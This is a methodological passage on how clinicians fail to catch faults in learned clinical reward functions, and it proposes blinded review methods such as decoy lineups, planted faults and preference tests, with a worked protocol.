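People may not act on a fault even when an explanation clearly shows it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Others came with predictions from an AI model, and some of the models were deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions either alone or with an image showing what the model had used. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants, but MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* refers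 to data from more than 450.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw sound predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy, and explanations did not help them recover. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanation images clearly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

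These clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing a model, so the result does not measure how often plausibility reviews catch faults. It does show that seeing a fault is not enough, because the clinician must also conclude that the prediction is unreliable and set it aside. Someone reviewing a reward has even more to reason through, since she must work out how an odd weight would affect the treatment policy.

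Later work mostly agrees that explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated explanation maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. A typical plausibility review collects ratings like these, which do not measure whether anyone would notice a bad map.

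*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) shuffled the explanations of an insulin-dosing model in 10 cases without telling the clinicians. The study scored the accuracy of the doses and the clinicians' confidence, so it measures whether faulty explanations change decisions, not how often clinicians spot them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which the user does not know what fault to look for. They added artificial cues to training images and checked that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: those that highlight influential parts of the input, test for a named concept, or list influential training examples. None worked well when the user did not know the cue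 in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that highlight parts of the input also sometimes gave false alarms, indicating that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Both papers compare explanations of models that rely on a cue with those of models that do not. An engineer reviewing a single cost map has no such comparison, so she is closer to the user in Adebayo and colleagues' harder case.

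### Too much to look at

Seeing a model's weights can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Most experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from the display.

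The model added $350,000 to its predicted price for each bathroom. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high, and measured how far people's own estimates were from the model's price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
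| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before they heard about the model | no difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | two-feature model only | worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | a message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | no difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice that the apartment was strange because the weights overloaded them. The warning's effect fits this explanation, and the model with eight visible weights gave the worst results on several measures in the first two experiments. But the display in the fourth experiment had only two weights, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload." If two weights can keep people from noticing that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, 29 reward curves could easily distract a clinician from the one that matters.

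The researchers had no such trouble. They read the weights, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the strange apartment accordingly. They were looking for an input that would break the model, while the participants were trying to estimate a price. Clinicians reviewing a reward are in the researchers' position if they look for a patient who would be treated badly under it, and closer to the participants' if they are asked whether the weights look reasonable.

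When a model is large enough, even its creators stop reading all of it. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms. To show that it was readable, they took three patients and presented the six terms that added most to each one's risk.

### Results that match expectations

Reviewers mostly look for things that surprise them, so they are likely to miss faults that produce no surprise. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the fewest people found the duplicate labels for federal employees, which did not produce a strange result like the jump at age 38. With 11 participants, the difference between one person finding a problem and four finding it could be chance. But the practitioners who chose between rewards for Hungry-Thirsty had similar trouble, and the worse rewards in that task ranked the states in the order people expected.

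A model can also shape the expectations people later use to judge it. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. People who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions. The researchers suspect these participants had learned the price per bathroom and per square foot. The team changed the design so that everyone gave all their estimates before learning about the model.

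The same could happen to a clinician who has discussed the features with the researchers or seen an earlier version of the reward. The final version may then match her expectations partly because the project shaped them. Expectations formed beforehand are still a reviewer's best tool. The asthma rule stood out only because people were sure that asthma is dangerous.

### Explaining oddities away

Reviewers can notice a surprising result and still miss the fault if they immediately rationalize what they see. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study noticed the planted fault, a peak in income at age 38, and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

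In the survey, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half of the 197 data scientists, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct names. But they rated the explanations as equally reasonable and the model as equally ready for use, and they were no more likely to mention a suspicion. Across both groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready. One person who saw the scrambled names listed education, work, marriage and race as signs of high income and concluded that this "makes actual sense".

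People with more machine-learning experience were slightly less confident in the model (correlation −0.27). Nonsense explanations lowered people's confidence but did little to change what they were willing to do, so a plausibility review that records only approval or rejection would miss that doubt.

In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement, which could change people's insurance and activity, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also raised the possibility that the second jump was an artefact and proposed refitting the model on other samples to check, but they report no such test. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) later gave a general rule that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". That may well be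 true, but having a ready explanation for any such jump makes it easier to skip the test.

The explanation for the asthma rule was also found after the fact, but it was right. Unlike these others, it rests on a fact outside the model. Hospitals sent asthmatics directly to intensive care, and anyone with the admission records could check that. Chang and colleagues' untested explanation for the high reward at a systolic pressure of 200 is about as well supported as the story about retirement.

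### Outcomes and motives

Hegselmann and colleagues could test their mortality model's predictions against the outcomes of 3,236 stays it had not seen, so they could have detected a badly wrong model without consulting doctors. An inferred reward cannot be checked this way because there is no observed outcome to compare it with.

Checking predictions against outcomes would not have exposed the asthma fault, however, because new patients from the same hospitals would have received the same intensive care, and the model would have predicted their deaths correctly. Caruana describes the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it is used to decide treatment. Insurers want to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they actually receive, while a doctor deciding whether to admit one needs to know what would happen without that care. It took medical knowledge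 to recognize that these were different questions. Checking a learned reward against doctors' recorded decisions can miss a fault in the same way.

Experts' own knowledge is also less secure for rewards. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous from a large body of evidence independent of the model, but a doctor's knowledge of what she and her colleagues are trying to achieve comes partly from introspection, which can be wrong or incomplete. In Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's example, an intensivist doesn't mention that she keeps vasopressor doses low.

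Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured a small gap between what people report and what they do. In their first experiment, people reported more confidence in the model with two visible weights than in the model with eight hidden ones, but they followed both equally closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence, and the participants were members of the public estimating prices, so this is only modest evidence about clinicians. IRL learns from what people do, which can differ from what they report about their reasons.

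A doctor who disagrees with a risk model about whether asthma is dangerous is almost certainly right, but a learned reward may be right about what doctors want even when a doctor disagrees with it. The reward summarises thousands of decisions, while she relies on her memory of her own. Reviewers who flag every surprising weight would therefore probably raise more false alarms on rewards than on risk models.

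## Making the review systematic and blinded

Other fields use procedures that would fix many of the weaknesses of plausibility reviews. Statisticians hide a real graph among decoys, health economists have published advice on validating models, and researchers have written checks for self-driving reward functions. None of the clinical or cost-map studies that interpreted a learned reward reports a blinded review. The insulin-dosing study with shuffled explanations came closest, but it explained a dosing model rather than a learned reward.

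### Predictions before the fit

A reviewer who sees a surprising weight can usually find a reason for it afterward. If she writes down what she expects before anyone fits the reward, the researchers can count how many weights differ from her expectations. Her form for a reward on low blood pressure might look like this made-up example.

| Feature | Reward should | Best range | Importance | Reject if |
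|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | rise, then fall | 65 to 85 | 1 | it is highest below 55 |
| Lactate | fall | below 2 | 2 | it rises anywhere above 2 |
| Urine output | rise, then level off | above 50 ml an hour | 3 | it falls as output recovers from zero |
| Vasopressor dose | fall | none needed | 4 | it rises with the dose |

The last column matters most. If the intensivist who reviewed Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward had written "reject below 50" beforehand, the learned blood pressure limit of about 47 would have counted as a failed prediction. The researchers could still have defended the limit, but they would have had a reason to test their explanation on new records.

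The form also lets researchers estimate how likely a match is by chance. If the signs of eight unrelated weights were random, they would match at least seven of eight predictions only 3.5% of the time. A predicted range is harder to score, because a range that covers most of the recorded values will almost always match. Researchers can fit the same reward to shuffled records and check how often the resulting curves peak inside the predicted range.

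Because the weights on correlated features can swap signs, the form should also include questions about changes a patient could undergo, such as all three blood pressures rising by 10 together.

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, warn that a researcher who tests only what she specified in advance may miss an obvious problem that nobody anticipated, which they call a "missed discovery". Reviewers therefore also need space for free comments, which the researchers should count separately from the failed predictions.

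### Independent ratings

Several clinicians should rate the learned reward alone before they discuss it. Simple agreement between them can mislead. Suppose two clinicians each approve 18 of 20 rewards, and they reject different ones. They agree on 16 of 20, or 80%, but two people who approved 90% of rewards at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

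Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two clinicians it is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11.

Reviewers can agree very closely when the scale is clear. The three clinicians who scored discharge summaries for *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reached a weighted kappa of 0.917, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Their scale described every point in words, although it was also easy to agree on whether a patient had died. By contrast, the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study disagreed when asked only whether to include a part of the model. A rating form for weights should also describe each point, for example "contradicts how I would treat most patients".

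Questionnaire designers use the content validity index, the share of experts who rate an item 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. If five of six clinicians give a weight one of those ratings, its index is 0.83. Six clinicians rating at random would reach that level on 11% of weights. Three clinicians rating at random would all rate a weight favourably 13% of the time, or about one weight in a set of eight.

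If the ratings differ widely, the researchers can run a Delphi process. Each expert sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then rates again, usually for two or more rounds. Experts can then change their minds without having to defend themselves to a senior colleague. But the process tends to produce agreement whether or not the group is right, so researchers should publish both the first-round and final ratings.

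### Who judges, and what they judge

*Model transparency and validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012) sets out recommendations for the models health economists use to predict the costs and effects of treatments. The recommendations come from a task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making, which lists five kinds of validation. In face validity, experts evaluate a model's structure, data sources, assumptions and results. The other four are checking the code, comparing the model with other models, comparing it with real-world results, and comparing its predictions with later events. The task force considers the last two the strongest.

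Most studies that interpret learned rewards review only the results. If the task force's list were applied to IRL, experts would also examine the features, the records, and the assumptions about how well the clinicians were pursuing their goals. A clinician who doesn't understand maximum-entropy models can still answer questions such as "Did doctors in this unit see anything at the bedside that the database leaves out?"

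A claim of face validity doesn't help a reader choose between papers, because nearly everyone who builds these models makes it. *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, a systematic review, reports that every study it covered assessed face validity, while 53% compared the model with outside data.

The choice of judges varies.

- For *Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain*, the judges were experts in decision modelling and collaborators on the trial that informed the model.
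- For *Developing a fall prevention intervention economic model*, a Delphi panel first helped choose the health states to include. Five team members who were not on the panel drafted the structure, and the project team then judged it.
- For *Validation of the Prevention Impacts Simulation Model (PRISM)*, specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed the parts that matched their expertise. More CDC specialists reviewed the documentation before the agency released the model.

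The trial collaborators and the project team knew the subject well but had a stake in the model. The CDC specialists were more independent of the modelling team, although their agency was publishing the tool. For a learned reward, the safest judges are clinicians who did not choose the features and do not work with the authors, preferably from a different hospital.

PRISM also offers a way to save experts' time. The model has more than 3,000 inputs, so the team first varied each input on its own to see how much the main results changed. The specialists received written instructions and a questionnaire, and reviewed only the inputs with the largest effects. A researcher with 29 reward curves could remove each curve in turn, count how many treatment recommendations change, and show clinicians the eight curves with the largest effects. This could miss a fault that involves two curves if each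 looks unimportant alone.

### Hiding the real reward among decoys

Buja and colleagues proposed a test for graphs modeled on the police lineup. A viewer sees 20 graphs, one of real data and 19 of simulated data with no pattern, and picks the one that looks most different. If the real data have no pattern either, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real graph, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

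A lineup for a learned reward could work as follows.

1. An administrator who will not act as a reviewer makes 19 copies of the records and shuffles the doctors' actions among the patients in each copy.
2. She fits a reward to each copy with exactly the settings used for the real records.
3. She rescales all 20 tables to the same overall size, applies the same simplification to each, and puts the real one in a random position.
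4. Each reviewer, working alone, picks the table that best describes what doctors are trying to achieve and writes down what led to the choice.

The third step stops reviewers from using irrelevant clues. Fitted weights tend to be small when actions are random, so a reviewer might otherwise recognise the real table by its large numbers. The function described in R Documentation's *The line-up protocol* can handle the random placement, and by default it puts the real data in a random position among 20 panels.

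With three reviewers who choose independently, the chance that two or more pick the real table by luck is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

Reviewers of the same lineup are not fully independent, because the same table may stand out to all of them. If all three always picked the same table, the chance that they would all pick the real one by luck is 0.05. The true figure lies between this and the figure for independent reviewers. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) replaces the simple calculation with a "Visual distribution" designed for several people viewing one lineup. The researchers also built five versions of each lineup, with the same real plot and different decoys. Changing the decoys only partly helps, because a real table that is unusual by chance will stand out in every version. If three reviewers saw different decoys and always picked the most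 extreme table, two or more would still pick the real one by luck about 4% of the time.

A pattern can be real even if most viewers miss it. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) gives an example in which 12 of 72 people picked the real graph from a lineup of 20. Between three and four correct picks would be expected by chance, and if the viewers guessed independently, 12 or more would occur about twice in 10,000 attempts. Yet five out of six viewers chose wrongly, so a lineup shown to a single clinician could easily miss a pattern like this.

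Researchers who tuned an IRL reward usually cannot review it themselves, because they have typically looked at dozens of versions of it. Buja and colleagues allow an analyst to run a lineup on herself only once, because after that she has seen the real graph and may recognise it. Researchers could still use lineups during development if software hid the real table from the start, and they could recruit outsiders to review the final version.

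Buja and colleagues named a second procedure after the Rorschach inkblot test. The viewer looks at a series of graphs with no pattern and reports any discoveries, all of which are false. An administrator may include the real graph with a known probability to keep the viewer alert. For a plausibility review, a clinician would see 10 tables fitted to shuffled actions and say which are plausible. If she approved six, her approval of the real table would be weak evidence in its favor.

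A lineup shows only that the real table differs from noise. If every doctor in the records made the same mistake, the reward would reflect that mistake and the real table would still stand out. The test is more informative if the administrator shuffles actions only among patients with similar severity scores. The decoys then still show sicker patients getting more treatment, so reviewers have to recognize something more specific to pick out the real table.

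A lineup can be informative even when reviewers fail to pick out the real table. In the earlier blood pressure drug example, shuffling did not change the linear weight, so 20 such tables would look alike and reviewers should do no better than guessing.

The administrator can make a decoy cost map by pairing each scene with a route recorded in a different scene and learning from the mismatched pairs. Some of these routes will run through trees, so the decoy should assign costs to the wrong things.

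### Telling the policy from the doctors

Sargent's list of validation techniques for simulation models includes a Turing test, in which experts try to tell a model's output from the real system's. Buja and colleagues describe a similar comparison in 1950s astronomy, in which Scott and others used printed tables of random numbers to generate a photographic plate of about 2,700 fictitious galaxies, to compare with a processed version of a real plate.

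For a learned reward, a clinician would see 20 patients, each with two series of doses, one given by a doctor and one recommended by the policy derived from the reward. If she identifies the doctor's series in 15 or more cases, which happens by chance about 2% of the time, the policy is doing something doctors don't. The linear reward from Chang and colleagues would probably fail this test quickly, since its policy never gave a vasopressor.

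Unlike in a lineup, the reward passes this test when the expert fails, so the test is easy to pass with only a few patients. It is also weak evidence about the reward itself, because a policy that copied the doctors would pass.

Researchers check topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes, with an intruder test. A person sees several words from one theme and one that doesn't belong, and tries to find the odd one out. A reward table can be tested the same way by replacing one of its eight rows with the same row from a shuffled fit. A reviewer who guesses will find the intruder one time in eight. If clinicians find it much more often, the remaining rows make sense together, but they could still describe the wrong goals.

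### Planting known faults

Lineups measure whether a reviewer can distinguish a reward from noise, but most wrong rewards are not noise. Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch realistic faults by planting some. They might flip a sign, swap the weights of two features, move a threshold from 65 to 85, or make one weight ten times too large.

Planting faults in the real reward is a mistake, because nobody knows whether it was right in the first place. Most of the signs in Chang and colleagues' linear reward already looked wrong, so flipping one at random would more often make the table look better than worse. The researchers should start from rewards they wrote themselves for a simulated hospital. They should compute the best policy before and after each change, and discard any change that leaves treatment nearly the same. Otherwise they would count a reviewer as wrong for accepting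 a harmless change.

Suppose a clinician flags 13 of 20 faulty tables. Her hit rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 82%. The set must also include unaltered tables to measure false alarms. If she flags four of 20 unaltered tables, her false alarm rate is 20%, with an interval from about 8% to 42%. With only 20 tables of each kind, the two intervals nearly touch, so even a fairly good reviewer would be hard to distinguish from a poor one.

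The result also depends on which faults the researchers choose. Flipped signs are probably easier to spot than wrong trade-offs, so the researchers should report a hit rate for each type. Reviewers who know that faults are present will search harder than a collaborator who is emailed a table and asked "Does this look right?", so the measured hit rate is likely to be higher than in an ordinary review.

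### Checks from self-driving cars

Reviewers can also compare a reward with judgements that almost everyone shares, without looking at its weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes eight such "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The right-hand column below adapts the checks to a learned clinical reward.

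| Check | Sign of trouble in a driving reward | Equivalent in a clinical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | it pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | it pays for a treatment regardless of the patient's condition |
| Preference order | it ranks two trips differently from people | it ranks two patients' courses differently from clinicians |
| Risk tolerance | it accepts more crashes than people would | it accepts more deaths in exchange for shorter stays |
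| Loopholes | trained policies repeatedly do something bad that it pays for | the policy keeps patients on a ventilator to collect reward |
| Missing outcomes | it ignores something people care about | it has no term for drug doses |
| Redundant outcomes | it measures one outcome twice | it includes three blood pressures |
| Trial-and-error tuning | designers adjusted it until agents performed well | researchers changed settings until the weights looked sensible |
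| Incomplete description | the paper omits the discount factor or time step | the same |

The researchers applied the checks to published driving rewards, all written by people. For the preference check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of them the car that crashed received the higher reward.

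The risk check finds the chance of success p at which the reward is indifferent between staying parked and driving:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Take the earlier driving reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Solving 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p) gives p = 5/6, so this reward favours driving even if one trip in six ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To demand 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

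Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

One objection is that a realistic crash penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to drive at all. The researchers reply that designers can start with a good policy or raise the penalty gradually during training, while keeping the true reward fixed. The problem with IRL is different, because careful drivers rarely crash. Their recordings therefore contain almost no information about how bad a crash is, and the learned penalty may be nearly arbitrary. Asking experts directly how much risk is acceptable would supply the missing information.

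A preference check might also have caught the problem with Yu and colleagues' learned ventilator reward. If vital signs are identical, the printed weights give 2.8 for 10 steps on the ventilator and about 1.4 for coming off and staying off for 10 steps. A clinician who saw those totals for a patient able to breathe unaided would object. Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment score extends this check from one pair of treatment courses to a whole ranking.

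The checks still rely on someone thinking of the right comparison. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It argues that driving is too complex for people to verify some of the checks by hand, including whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour. It suggests starting from software that automatically generates dangerous traffic situations. Similarly, a patient simulator could search for bad cases by finding the simulated patients whose treatment under the learned reward differs most from what doctors gave.

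### Choosing the test questions

If a few comparisons can expose a bad reward, the researcher needs to know which ones to use. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied how to build the shortest test that shows whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's. They compare such a test to a driving test.

The method works for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each time a person prefers one course of events A to another course B, a reward with weights w agrees only if

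w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where Φ adds up the features along each course. Every answer therefore rules out some weights, and a reward passes the test if its weights satisfy all the inequalities. The inequality has to be strict, because a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise pass every question.

Suppose a clinical reward has two features, hours with blood pressure in range and units of vasopressor. A clinician answers two questions.

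- She prefers 10 hours in range with 4 units to 6 hours with 1 unit. This requires 4w₁ + 3w₂ > 0.
- She prefers 9 hours in range with 1 unit to 10 hours with 6 units. This requires −w₁ − 5w₂ > 0.

If an hour in range is worth 1, each unit of the drug must cost between 0.2 and about 1.33.

| Weight on an hour in range | Weight on a unit of drug | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
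| 1 | −0.5 | agrees | agrees |
| 1 | −0.1 | agrees | disagrees |
| 1 | −2 | disagrees | agrees |

All three rewards have the right signs, and someone reading the weights would probably approve them all. The two questions catch both wrong trade-offs.

Brown and colleagues remove the many questions whose answers are implied by earlier ones. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two questions were enough to verify any robot that acts rationally on a reward of this form. One asked whether the robot would rather finish than keep crossing ordinary ground, and the other whether it would rather cross ground than water. In a driving simulator, they generated 100 preferences from a simulated person and cut them down to a test. One test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions.

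A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. People answer inconsistently and may care about things the features do not measure. Brown and colleagues consider the shared linear features their biggest assumption. A clinician who prefers the first course because the patient was awake cannot express that preference through hours and units. Her answers would shift the acceptable range for the drug's cost, and the test might fail a good reward.

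Brown and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions where the two courses are nearly equal in value, so that a slightly imperfect reward can still pass. In a clinical review, that would mean keeping only the comparisons on which clinicians mostly agree. The researchers should record the clinicians' answers before fitting the reward and must not use them in the fitting, or the test would only show that the training worked.

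### A worked protocol

The following invented protocol is for reviewing a reward learned from records of treatment for low blood pressure. An administrator prepares the material and knows the answers. The six reviewers are intensivists who are not authors, did not choose the features and do not work at the hospital that supplied the records. The researchers have already chosen up to eight features for the reward. The hours are estimates.

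| Step | What each clinician does | Time each | Time for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictions | fills in the form for eight features | 45 min | 4.5 h |
| 2. Comparisons | chooses the better of two patients' courses, 12 times | 30 min | 3 h |
| 3. Second round | sees the group's anonymous answers and may revise them | 30 min | 3 h |
| 4. Training | learns to read reward tables and practises on examples | 30 min | 3 h |
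| 5. Planted faults | passes or flags 40 tables from a simulator, half of them faulty | 2 h | 12 h |
| 6. Lineup | picks one table out of 20 | 30 min | 3 h |
| 7. Rating | sees the real reward and rates each weight from 1 to 4 | 30 min | 3 h |
| 8. Discussion | discusses the disputed weights with the others | 1 h | 6 h |
| Total | | 6 h 15 min | 37.5 h |

The order of the steps protects the blinding. Clinicians make their predictions and comparisons before they see any reward, and the researchers fit the reward after step 3. The tables in step 5 come from a simulator, not the real reward, so nobody can recognise the real one in the lineup. Each clinician gets a different set of 40 tables, which gives 120 judgements of faulty tables and 120 of sound ones.

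Before fitting anything, the researchers publish the rules for passing. The panel must flag at least half of the planted faults and no more than 30% of the sound tables, or its opinion of the real reward does not count. At least three of the six clinicians must pick the real table from the lineup. By chance, this would happen about 0.2% of the time if they chose independently and 5% of the time if they always chose alike. The reward must also agree with the panel on at least 10 of the 12 comparisons. A reward that ranked the courses at random would do this about 2% of the time. Any weight that contradicts a majority prediction goes on a list for testing.

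Suppose the panel flags 78 of the 120 faulty tables and 24 of the 120 sound ones. The hit rate is 65% (interval about 56% to 73%), and the false alarm rate is 20% (interval about 14% to 28%). The true intervals are somewhat wider because judgements by the same clinician tend to be similar. Four clinicians pick the real table, and the reward matches 11 of the 12 comparisons. One weight contradicts the predictions, because the reward responds more strongly to creatinine than to blood pressure.

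The researchers refit the reward on several random samples of the records instead of explaining the creatinine weight straight away, as someone would under the old procedure. If the weight persists, they test it against the fluid doses in records they did not use for fitting. In the paper, they report the weight, the prediction it contradicted and the test result, whatever it is.

The six clinicians would spend 37.5 hours in total, about one working week. The researchers would spend far longer, because they must fit 19 shuffled rewards, build the simulator and prepare 240 tables. A smaller team could ask three clinicians to do only steps 1, 2, 6 and 7, which would take them under seven hours in total. That version keeps the predictions, the comparisons and the blinding, but it gives no hit rate, so a reader would not know how many wrong rewards the same three clinicians would have approved.
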